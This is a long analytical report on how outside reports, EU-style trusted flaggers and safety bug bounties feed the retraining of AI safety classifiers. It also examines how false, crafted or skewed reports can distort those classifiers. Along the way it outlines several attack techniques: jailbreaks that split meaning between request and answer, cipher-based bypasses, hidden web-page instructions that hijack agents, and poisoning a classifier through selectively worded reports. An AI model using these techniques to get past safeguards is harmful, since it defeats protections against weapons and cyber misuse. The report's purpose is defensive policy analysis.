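# Using privileged outside reporters to improve AI safety classifiers without being manipulated

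## How an outside report can change a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a small AI system that works beside a larger one, such as the model behind a chatbot. It screens users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks or reroutes whatever it scores as dangerous. AI companies rely on these classifiers most in areas where an answer could help someone do great damage, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. No company draws the line between dangerous and harmless correctly the first time, so companies keep adjusting their classifiers after release, guided partly by reports from outsiders, including security researchers, other firms, government testers and ordinary users. Report-driven retraining means changing a classifier's rules, threshold or training data because of such reports.

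A privileged reporter is an outside organisation or person whose reports a company handles faster, or with more trust, than those of ordinary users. European law has a similar arrangement, under which online platforms must give priority to notices of illegal content from certified bodies called trusted flaggers. Privilege is useful because a specialist in nerve agents will recognise a dangerous answer that a general complaints desk would miss. But the same classifier screens everybody's requests, so anyone who can influence the classifier can change what millions of people may ask.

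### What the classifier does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Classifiers are a large part of the difference between the two. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5 instead. Opus 5 has weaker biological skills, so the user gets a less capable answer.

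A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. It usually gives each exchange a score, and the company picks a threshold above which the classifier blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got past. To reduce both kinds of error, a company instead needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. That requires better training examples, which outside reports can supply.

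Companies also accept some false positives on purpose. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that a minor jailbreak of a model with a wide margin reaches only material inside the margin, which was unlikely to be dangerous. A universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, gets past the margin and reaches the harmful material too. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, so more legitimate cybersecurity work gets blocked. In its published list of cyber safeguards, the company sorts requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and says that it still blocks a large fraction of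 the "low-risk dual use" class, which includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find.

What a classifier allows and blocks depends first on its constitution, the set of written rules from which the company generates training examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes large numbers of imaginary requests and answers on both sides of each rule. The company then translates them into other languages, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, adds a fixed set of harmless queries and trains the classifier on all of this data. Editing one sentence in the constitution can therefore change many training examples.

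The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Human attackers did better than the machine-written prompts. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, one of the 339 people who attacked it found a universal jailbreak.

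That first system read requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to split the meaning between the two. They would have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the request. To limit the computing this takes, they put a probe in front of it, a tiny classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes as it writes. The probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. In a month's trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, and about 198,000 attempts to break it turned up one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and an 87% drop in refusals. The 87%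 figure overstates the new design's effect. In the paper's own side-by-side comparison, the older design already refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% must have come from something else.

Outside reports were still necessary after these gains. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the new system, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with much effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

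### From a report to a released update

Seven steps lie between an outsider's report and a changed classifier: intake, checking, grading, conversion into rules or data, retraining, testing and release.

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws. Existing channels collect very different amounts of information. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and counted 7 fields on one of OpenAI's forms and 53 on that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. A reporter who knows somebody at the company can supply the rest in a phone call, so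 privileged access often starts informally, well before anyone writes a policy on it.

Checking a report means testing whether the prompt still works and whether the answer it produces is dangerous. Grading then means deciding how serious the finding is and how fast the company should respond.

Once the company converts a report into a change to the classifier, the report starts to affect people who had nothing to do with it. The company can rewrite a rule in the constitution, which affects a whole class of requests, or move the threshold, which affects every subject the classifier covers. It can also add the reported exchange to the training data. Because a single exchange changes a classifier little, the company may also use a language model to turn it into many similar examples, which is called synthetic expansion (the research papers call it proliferation). The effects of new examples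 are harder to predict, because they extend to whatever the retrained classifier treats as similar.

After retraining, the company has to test the classifier for both kinds of error. It has to test separate parts of the traffic, which testers call slices, because a classifier can improve on average while getting much worse for one subject, language or type of user. If the results are good, the company releases the new classifier to everyone who uses the model.

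In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Their report reached the US government, whose response took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic released the new classifier knowing that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic believed the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. If so, a report about something nearly harmless made the model less useful to programmers. Later in 2026, Fable 5.1 restored some of that usefulness. Anthropic says its cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because users may now search for vulnerabilities with it.

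Anthropic's August update loosened its biology classifier. The company rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which benign uses to allow, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then generated training data from the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. This is the clearest public description of the process, but Anthropic does not name the outside experts or identify which of their comments changed a rule.

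Companies publish little about how reports enter training, and that gap limits everything one can say on the subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe bounty programmes that grade submissions against rubrics the submitters never see, under confidentiality agreements that cover even flaws the company has already fixed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and reports that even with those contacts he gets no guarantee that a company will act on a finding. Both men submit jailbreaks themselves and want better terms, so this is a complainant's account, but the programme rules they quote bear them out on confidentiality. (Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks is more open, as they acknowledge.)

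Much of the evidence therefore has to come from comparable systems with longer records: bug bounties for ordinary software, copyright notices, Europe's trusted flaggers, spam filters, and laboratory experiments on corrupted training data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested that bounties for AI safeguards could help in the same way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The comparison is imperfect because a software patch usually fixes one flaw, whereas a retrained classifier may start to treat many similar requests differently.

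### False reports, crafted reports and skewed reports

A false report describes misuse that never happened, or presents a harmless exchange as a dangerous one. The reporter may be lying or mistaken. If the company believes the report, the classifier learns to block something harmless. The company can catch many false reports by running the reported prompt and checking whether it produces the reported answer. Judging whether that answer is dangerous is harder, and the reporter may be the person best qualified to do it.

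A crafted report can pass that check because the attack it describes may be real. The harm comes from how the reporter chose or worded the examples. Someone who wanted a classifier to block questions about a rival's product could submit genuine attacks that all mention the product, so that the classifier learns to associate its name with danger. A reporter could also submit false positives chosen so that correcting them lets a later attack through. Both are data poisoning, which means deliberately supplying training data that makes a system err in a way the supplier wants.

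Reporter skew is the distortion that arises when true reports come mostly from some groups, so that the classifier learns their priorities. It can happen even when every reporter is honest. Suppose that two kinds of misuse each occur 1,000 times a month. A well-funded industry body looks out for the first and reports one case in ten. Nobody has the staff to look for the second, and one case in a hundred gets reported by chance. The company receives 100 true reports about the first problem and 10 about the second. If it adds them all to its training data, the classifier will be trained as if the first problem were ten times as common.

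Reporter skew can arise without bad faith. The industry body reports the problems it finds, which are the ones it pays people to look for. Checking each report would not reveal the skew, since all 110 would pass. The problem is the reports that nobody sent, including those from people whose harmless requests the classifier now blocks.

Suppose an AI company gives an association of pesticide makers a fast-track channel for reports because the association's chemists know how people misuse such compounds. The members run customer-help chatbots on the company's model, and the association sends in 40 reports from their logs. In 25 of them, somebody was trying to get dangerous instructions. The other 15 concern ordinary questions about the health effects of the members' products, such as whether a weedkiller raises the risk of cancer or whether spray from the next field could explain a child's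 headaches.

If the company labels all 40 files as harmful, 15 of them will train the classifier to treat health questions about a pesticide as dangerous, and synthetic expansion would multiply those 15 along with the rest. An overcautious clerk may have forwarded them, or a legal department with pending lawsuits may have picked them out, but the company receives the same 40 files either way.

Throwing the 15 out doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining 25 are true but all about pesticides. Unless the training data also includes many harmless questions that mention the same products, the classifier may treat the product names themselves as a sign of danger. Real classifiers already have a boundary near this one. After the August update, Fable 5 answers more everyday questions about symptoms but still hands toxicology requests to a weaker model. A parent's question about spray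 and headaches could fall on either side. If the classifier puts it on the wrong side, the association has no reason to report the mistake, and the parent has no fast-track channel.

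## Choosing who gets a fast-track channel

A company that opens a fast-track channel has to decide whom to admit, what they may report on, how long they keep their access and what would make them lose it. Social networks and online marketplaces have faced the same choices for years. At first they picked their own reporters. Since 2024 national regulators have also certified trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on how online platforms must handle illegal content. There were 90 of these flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*).

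### From YouTube's scheme to Article 22

In Europe, a platform is not liable for illegal material its users post as long as it deals with the material once notified. Anyone may send a notice, and platforms feared being swamped by unfounded ones. Many years ago, YouTube responded by recognising certain informants as trustworthy, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. The scheme still exists as the Priority Flagger Program and accepts organisations with expertise in any policy area.

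Others set up similar schemes, including Meta's partner programme. The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) identified 47 through desk research and interviews: 31 run by platforms, 12 by civil-society groups and four by governments (Radel-Cormann, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, 2026). They most often covered intellectual property, online abuse and the protection of minors. The organisers often chose members by reputation, which takes little effort but favours groups they already know and gives rejected applicants no basis for an appeal.

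Article 22 of the DSA created a second route that platforms do not control. An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in the country where it is established. If the coordinator awards it trusted flagger status, that status holds across the EU. Every platform the article covers must then prioritise notices the organisation submits within its area of expertise and decide on them without undue delay. Platforms may also keep their voluntary schemes.

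Trusted flaggers get an earlier decision on their notices, made by the same people under the same law, but the status does not let them remove content. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives platforms "sole responsibility" for deciding on each notice, and a platform that disagrees with a flagger can leave the content up.

Regulators were slow to appoint trusted flaggers. The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024, but by that July only Austria and Finland had appointed any, according to Euronews (2024). The earliest entry on the Commission's list is a Finnish copyright group, dated March 2024.

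### What an applicant has to show

Article 22 requires an applicant to have particular expertise in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content, to be independent of any online platform, and to do this work diligently, accurately and objectively. Each coordinator decides what evidence satisfies these conditions, and the evidence required differs between countries.

The best account of this process in practice is *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026). In October 2025 the researchers emailed all 46 flaggers then on the public list and spoke for about an hour each with representatives of the seven that agreed to be interviewed. People from five of those organisations later checked the findings in a 90-minute workshop. One flagger said that its application took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work by several people. Applicants had to supply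 financial and organisational records and prove that they had the necessary legal and language skills. The status brought no money, and one interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied for that reason. The sample was small and included no organisations that had given up or failed, so the deterrent effect could be larger than these accounts suggest.

The expertise condition can also exclude capable newcomers. When the system was 100 days old, *More Questions Than Flags* (Jahangir, Vialle and Moses, 2024) pointed out that applicants have to show a record of successful notices. A group that platforms have always ignored will struggle to show such a record.

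The main dispute about independence concerns money from platforms. One interviewee said their organisation had to show that it received none, or only negligible amounts. Yet Sekwenz and colleagues found platforms among the funding sources declared on the seven organisations' websites. In draft guidelines, the Commission says such funding does not automatically end an applicant's independence. BVDW (2026), the German digital industry's association, agrees, and wants regulators to ask whether the size and conditions of the funding could affect the applicant's judgement. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, wants regulators to ask about funding only where there are concrete grounds for doubt. That seems too lenient, because an applicant can list its funders in an afternoon, and a regulator that waits for grounds for doubt may never learn of any.

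Independence from platforms is only part of what most people would mean by independence, and Article 22 does not require a flagger to be indifferent to the outcome of its notices. Copyright bodies, for example, report copies of their own members' works. The pesticide association imagined earlier also has a real counterpart in CropLife Lietuva, the Lithuanian association of pesticide makers, which has been a trusted flagger for illegal products under European law since December 2024. One reason to admit such bodies is that a manufacturer can tell a counterfeit of its own product from the real thing, and few outsiders can. BVDW argues that regulators should judge applicants by the quality of their notices, not by whether they are commercial. That approach works well enough when the platform can check each notice against a fairly clear law, but it does not address reporter skew.

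The remaining condition of entry is scope, as a flagger has priority only within its designated areas. The interviewees said they kept strictly to theirs, but a designation can be broad. ECPAT Sweden, a children's rights group, is designated only for the protection of minors, while e-Enfance, a French child-protection charity, has eight areas, including illegal products and scams. Three of the seven organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues studied had registered for more areas than their own websites described. A broad designation weakens the test of expertise, because an organisation that has proved its competence in one field then gets priority in others.

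### Who holds the status

In April 2026 the Commission's list had 71 flaggers. Of these, 25 covered illegal speech, 25 scams and fraud, 23 intellectual property and 23 the protection of minors. Many flaggers cover several areas, so the figures overlap. Eleven dealt only with intellectual property. One, the French branch of the International Fund for Animal Welfare, dealt with animals.

The list does not sort flaggers by type, but Jahangir describes a mixture of child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A handful are public bodies, including the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, but none is a law enforcement body or an EU agency. Flaggers are unevenly spread across countries. In April, Italy had ten and Germany had four, while Spain and Poland had none.

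The work of applying probably explains part of this pattern. An anti-piracy firm can bill its clients for 200 hours of paperwork, whereas a helpline has to take those hours from staff who would otherwise answer the phone. Sekwenz and colleagues expect some causes to gain flaggers and others to be left behind, most likely those of communities that already lack representation. If they are right, reporter skew begins at admission, before anyone has sent a notice. Even a regulator that applied the three conditions fairly would end up with a skewed list, because it can choose only among those who apply.

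### What priority is worth in practice

Trusted flaggers have to publish a yearly report on the notices they sent, the kinds of content concerned and what the platforms did. e-Enfance, which runs France's 3018 helpline for young victims of online abuse, sent 1,946 notices as a trusted flagger in 2025. It spends 60 to 75 minutes on a typical report, or about 2,000 hours or more over the year. Its *Transparency Report 2025* sorts platforms into six levels by how they receive notices. The table shows these levels alongside removals for the platforms where the charity gives counts.

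| Level | How a flagger can send a notice | Platforms | Notices that led to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dedicated portal, with tracking | Meta, TikTok, Discord, eBay | 1,046 of 1,391 (75%) |
| 2 | Dedicated email or form, no tracking | Snapchat, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp | 178 of 378 (47%) |
| 3 | General official contact point, no guaranteed priority | Shein | no counts |
| 4 | General form that mentions trusted flaggers | X, Pinterest, Roblox, Reddit | 15 of 72 (21%) |
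| 5 | General form that does not mention them | Temu, Twitch, Yubo and others | no counts |
| 6 | No working channel | Doxbin, KikFriender and others | no counts |

Removal rates fall as the channel gets worse. The portal itself may not be the cause, since a company that builds a good one may also take such notices more seriously. TikTok accounts for most of the top row, and without it the rate there is 54%. Including Facebook, for which e-Enfance gives a rate of 30% but no counts, would lower that rate further. The charity also reports a removal rate of 70% for Google's Blogger, but its counts, 34 of 63, give 54%, which is the rate used for the table.

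Another flagger, the Lithuanian think tank Debunk.org, tracks disinformation and scams. It sent Meta 1,468 reports between April and December 2025, mostly about fraudulent shops and investments, illegal gambling and banned medical products. According to Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*, Meta took down the reported content in all but three cases (99.8%). Meta took 75.4 hours on average to decide, but the weekly average ranged from 7.4 hours to 332.8, nearly two weeks.

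Meta accepted nearly everything Debunk.org reported, but Instagram, which Meta also owns, removed 55.5% of what e-Enfance reported. Both flaggers supplied their own figures, but the difference in subject probably explains more of the gap. Debunk.org sent archived advertisements that broke Meta's own rules, many of them from networks of near-identical pages. Whether a message counts as harassment of a teenager can depend on who is speaking to whom and what happened at school last week. A flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues also reported a very high success rate and attributed it to working on intellectual property, which is "more black and white" than political content.

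Ranking reporters by how often the company agrees with them can be misleading. Debunk.org is close to perfect on that measure and e-Enfance is mediocre, but the platform may have been wrong in the disputed cases. A reporter who knows that the score decides future access also has a reason to send the easy cases and hold back the difficult ones, where outside expertise would be most useful.

Other flaggers say they get little priority in practice. Facebook took seven days to react when Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the vzbv, reported a fake animal sanctuary selling "handmade" cow shoes for €25 that cost €3 on Temu. AliExpress removed nothing after three notices in 2025, one of them about a toy that is illegal to sell anywhere in the EU. The vzbv has also filed a complaint with the regulator about Google, whose subsidiary invented the flagger system. One interviewee could send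 a platform no more than ten web addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour. Meta accepted 20 at a time, though the flagger had previously been able to send everything in one email.

There is less evidence of the platforms' views, because Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview any platforms, and Google, Temu and TikTok gave heise online no comment. BVDW says that many smaller platforms have received very few or no notices from trusted flaggers, and it objects to guidelines that would have them build special interfaces and staff dedicated teams. A monitored email address is surely enough for a platform that gets three notices a year.

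None of these figures measures accuracy. The EU keeps a public database in which platforms record their reasons for removing content, but one interviewee who had sent tens of notices could find perhaps fewer than ten there. When flaggers report content as illegal, platforms sometimes treat it as a breach of their own terms of service instead, and interviewees suspected that this hides many of the removals they had prompted. An independent reviewer would have to reassess a sample of notices to measure how often flaggers are right.

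### How a flagger loses the status

A platform that receives a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices from one flagger has to send the evidence to the coordinator that awarded the status. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the status during the investigation. If it finds that the flagger no longer meets the three conditions, it gives the flagger a chance to respond before revoking the status.

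This procedure sensibly prevents a platform from expelling a flagger it finds tiresome, and lets suspension take effect before the investigation ends, so a flagger under suspicion can't keep sending priority notices for months. But most of the evidence of inaccuracy will come from platforms, and if a platform wrongly rejects good notices, its records will make the flagger look careless. Jahangir and colleagues worried in 2024 that a coordinator under political pressure could use revocation to silence an independent group.

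People also disagree about whether the status should expire. The DSA sets no end date. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, warns in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* that organisations could keep their access after they have gone dormant or changed their purpose. It wants flaggers with government ties to reapply from scratch every two years and to meet a minimum standard of accuracy. Ireland already limits the term, and its regulator gave three organisations the status for three years, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. Renewal takes time, however, and a second 200-hour application would drive out the small groups that are already scarce. A short renewal based on the annual reports that flaggers must write anyway would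 avoid most of that burden.

BVDW points out that the Commission has no duty to notify platforms when a coordinator awards, suspends or revokes a flagger's status. A platform that doesn't keep checking the public database may therefore go on prioritizing a flagger that has lost its status.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) cover awarding, suspending and revoking trusted flagger status, and how platforms should handle notices. The Commission published them on 29 May 2026, took comments until 10 July and planned to adopt a final text in the second half of the year. In mid-November they were still a draft. The final version will not be binding, but BVDW expects regulators and auditors to treat it as the standard.

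### Critics, governments and pressure on flaggers

Trusted flaggers cannot remove content, and platforms often leave up what they report. X left up more than three quarters of what e-Enfance reported, and Roblox removed none of seven items. German critics have called flaggers an "opinion police" since the system began, which is therefore wrong if taken literally. Defenders also say that specialists make fewer mistakes than ordinary users, and that speed matters when the content is a child's intimate photographs or a live investment scam.

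EFF, an American digital-rights group, and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, made a more careful version of this criticism in July 2026, when they told the Commission that a badly run system could lead platforms to remove lawful speech. They still think the system can help platforms find illegal content. But moderators in a hurry may assume that a certified expert is right, particularly about another country's law. The published figures can't settle how often this happens, because a takedown rate of 99.8% could result either from excellent notices or from a platform removing whatever is reported without reading the notices.

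The danger is greatest when the flagger is part of the state. The Global Network Initiative argues that a government must accept judicial oversight and other safeguards when it formally orders a post removed, but could get the same result without them by sending a notice as a trusted flagger. The Commission therefore recommends in its draft guidelines that authorities with the power to order removals should not also be trusted flaggers, though an autonomous department without that power could still qualify. The initiative considers this too weak because a police unit that can't issue orders may still want particular content removed for the sake of an investigation. It would exclude law enforcement altogether, and EFF and ARTICLE 19 would generally do the same.

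Five months later, on 27 October 2026, the Commission published a plan that is hard to reconcile with its own draft. Frontex, the EU's border agency, would monitor public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal ones and apply for trusted flagger status. It could also ask national authorities to issue removal orders or to demand information about users. The Commission says that this would help against smuggling networks and that platforms would still decide on each notice. A coalition of 28 rights organisations wants the powers withdrawn, arguing that platforms would come to treat Frontex's notices as orders. The draft's wording may not cover Frontex, which would request orders rather than issue them, but a moderator has little reason to refuse a notice from an agency that can ask for an order the next day. Frontex would also monitor disinformation, much of which is legal, although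 trusted flaggers may report only illegal content.

Flaggers also come under pressure. REspect!, a youth foundation's reporting centre in Baden-Württemberg and the first flagger in Germany, faced hatred, ridicule and defamation after its appointment. HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, became a flagger in June 2025. That December, the US government imposed visa bans on its two leaders, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. According to heise online, Germany's other two flaggers, which deal with consumer protection and online trade, have attracted much less controversy.

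Flaggers also face less overt pressure. One told Sekwenz and colleagues that large pages it had reported had come back three or four times after their owners complained, and each time its staff had to start again. The same interviewee feared that platforms would try to discredit its evidence in court, leaving it to defend work it had done unpaid. These burdens fall most heavily on organisations that report powerful or popular people. If those organisations leave, the remaining flaggers will be those whose reports don't upset such people.

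Keeping flaggers' identities secret would protect them, but it would also make it impossible to see who has influence. Jahangir and colleagues suggested in 2024 that public bodies should always be named but that vulnerable civil-society groups needed more care. Under the draft guidelines, coordinators report the flagging organisation's identity to the Commission without passing on personal data about its staff. This protects the analyst who writes the notices, though it would not have helped HateAid's leaders, who are public figures.

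### What an AI company can borrow

An AI company could adopt several of these rules with little change. It could give each reporter priority only in a field where they have shown competence, so a nerve-agent specialist's reports on malware would go into the ordinary queue. It could require reporters to renew their admission every two or three years, and publish the names of the organisations it admits. A portal that confirms receipt and shows progress would spare reporters from having to chase updates, which flaggers complain about. If applying takes 200 unpaid hours, most applicants will probably be those with clients or budgets, so the company should keep the form short or help with the cost.

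An independence test like the European one in Article 22 could exclude useful reporters. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 technique, would probably not qualify because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its own models, but Anthropic would still have needed to know about the flaw. When the company can reproduce a technical finding, it makes more sense to accept reports from interested parties and require them to declare their interests. Independence matters more when the company has to rely on the reporter's judgement, such as a toxicologist's opinion that an answer is dangerous.

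The rule against combining notices with orders applies directly. A government institute that tests models is a useful reporter, but a ministry that can also take a model off the market is in Frontex's position or a stronger one, and the company will find it hard to treat its report as just one piece of evidence. The separation between certifier and platform is harder to copy. In Europe a regulator picks the flaggers and the platform judges their notices. An AI company does both, so a rejected applicant has nobody else to turn to. The company also writes the constitution it judges notices against, whereas a trusted flagger has to point to a law.

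The largest difference is what happens after the company accepts a report. A notice under the DSA concerns specific items. Debunk.org's 1,468 reports led to the removal of 26,255 pages, but Debunk.org had identified those pages and their owners could dispute the removals. If a platform accepts a bad notice, one person loses a post, learns the reason and can complain, whereas a classifier retrained on a bad report repeats the mistake for everyone. If a service handles 100 million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra one in 10,000, it refuses 10,000 more harmless requests a day, and none of the people affected can trace the refusal to a report or to the organisation that sent it.

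Suspending a reporter also achieves less for an AI company than for a platform. Once a coordinator suspends a flagger, the flagger's new notices lose priority, and the platform can review earlier notices and restore content it should not have removed. An AI company that expels a reporter still has a classifier trained on everything that reporter sent before, so it cannot rely on expulsion to correct a mistaken admission, as a platform largely can. Admission should get a reporter's submissions read quickly by someone competent, but the company should apply equally strict checks to everyone's reports before training on them.

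## Setting pay and terms for people who find flaws

Once a company has chosen whose reports to read first, what it offers those people largely determines what they look for and whether they hand over what they find. Europe's trusted flaggers work unpaid, but AI companies can pay. They run bug bounties for the failures they fear most, paying outsiders to find flaws under rules the company sets beforehand.

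### How a safety bounty works

In an ordinary software bounty, a tester who finds a flaw, such as a way to read other customers' passwords, sends the company the steps, and the company pays according to how bad the flaw is. A safety bounty needs a stricter definition of success, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to write something objectionable. Companies therefore set a specific test for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in August 2024, counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

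The rules also specify which model and subjects are in scope, who may take part and what participants may tell others. Anthropic began with invited testers so that it could answer each submission promptly. The testers attacked classifiers that had not yet been released, so the company could repair them before the public relied on them.

| Programme | Who can take part | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
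|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifier, from August 2024 | Invited testers | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | The same, for eight questions | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, unreleased classifier, May 2025 | Invited testers | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, July and August 2025 | Invited testers | One prompt that gets all ten questions answered in a fresh chat | $25,000 |
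| OpenAI, biology, from April 2026 | Invited testers | The same, for five questions | $25,000, then $50,000 from July |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, 2026 | Anyone | No reward | None |

### What the bounties have found

In the prototype test, Anthropic counted 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifier at least three times. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and none got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and frequent refusals make a classifier easier to defend.

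Anthropic had reduced those refusals by the time of the public challenge. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants then did so within two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline universal, because the attacker had to feed the model parts of the last answer. The remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised two prizes totaling $30,000, and it added $25,000 for the two entrants who won neither. HackerOne ran the bounty with Anthropic, and its *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the totals as four winning teams and $55,000.

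The two tests differed in too many ways, including the number of questions and the classifier itself, to show that an open contest finds what invited experts miss. Anthropic also announced the prizes only on the third day, so the money may have drawn in people who would otherwise have stayed away. Entrants learned quickly from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out to learn this. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all results should have been different.

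For its next round, Anthropic (2025) went back to invited testers and offered them up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier. After the round ended on 18 May, it moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. It also started accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and public forums, so reporters no longer had to have invented the attack themselves.

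OpenAI has kept its biology bounties private. OpenAI (2025) launched the first in July 2025, with a second prize of $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. A month later, in its bounty for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger the company's moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and dropped the second prize. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but gave no results from earlier rounds. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it doubled the reward because testers kept winning or because good testers had stopped applying.

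OpenAI's 2026 Safety Bug Bounty is open to the public and covers different failures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, these include hidden instructions on a web page that make ChatGPT's agent leak a user's data or do something harmful. Jailbreaks are out of scope. A hidden-instruction attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which makes reports easier to check but excludes some serious flaws. For example, an instruction that hijacks only one agent in ten would still hijack about 1,000 if it reached 10,000.

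### What the money rewards

Paying only for failures the company can reproduce makes it unprofitable to lie about facts. A tester who invents a jailbreak earns nothing, because the model refuses when the company runs the prompt. This deters people who report for the bounty, but it does little against a reporter who wants the classifier to change, such as the pesticide association with its 15 health questions, because that reporter benefits from the change even without payment.

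Bounties also influence what even honest testers report. If the payment rises with severity, a tester who has collected a hundred answers will send the most alarming one. If the company pays per finding, a tester can earn more by splitting one finding into several reports. Suppose that writing requests in a cipher gets past a classifier on 20 subjects, and that the company pays $5,000 per finding. One report on the cipher earns $5,000, whereas 20 reports, one for each subject, could earn $100,000. Besides the extra expense, splitting misleads anyone who later counts the reports, because they will see 20 separate problems and may add 20 sets of examples to the training data.

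A single prize for a universal jailbreak removes the reason to split findings but gives testers a reason to hold them back. A tester who has two universal jailbreaks is not entitled to anything extra for submitting both in one round, since the main prize goes to the first, and may do better to save the second for the next model. Testers can also earn more by waiting if the company raises the prize. In April 2026 OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and eleven weeks later it was offering $50,000 for the same thing. A tester who foresaw the increase would have earned more on average by waiting, and leaving the flaw open in the meantime, as long as the chance of somebody else winning first was below one half.

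OpenAI handled this better in its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when OpenAI raised those rewards in November, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting payment and paid the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Promising the same for safety bounties would cost little and would remove one reason for reporters to wait.

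According to the same announcement, finding an exceptional flaw in OpenAI's software can now earn up to $172,000, more than three times the reward for getting its best model to explain biological weapons in full. So somebody with the skills for both will probably look at the software first. The safety bounties cover biology, chemistry and, at times, cyberattacks, and none of the programmes described here pays for reports of harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

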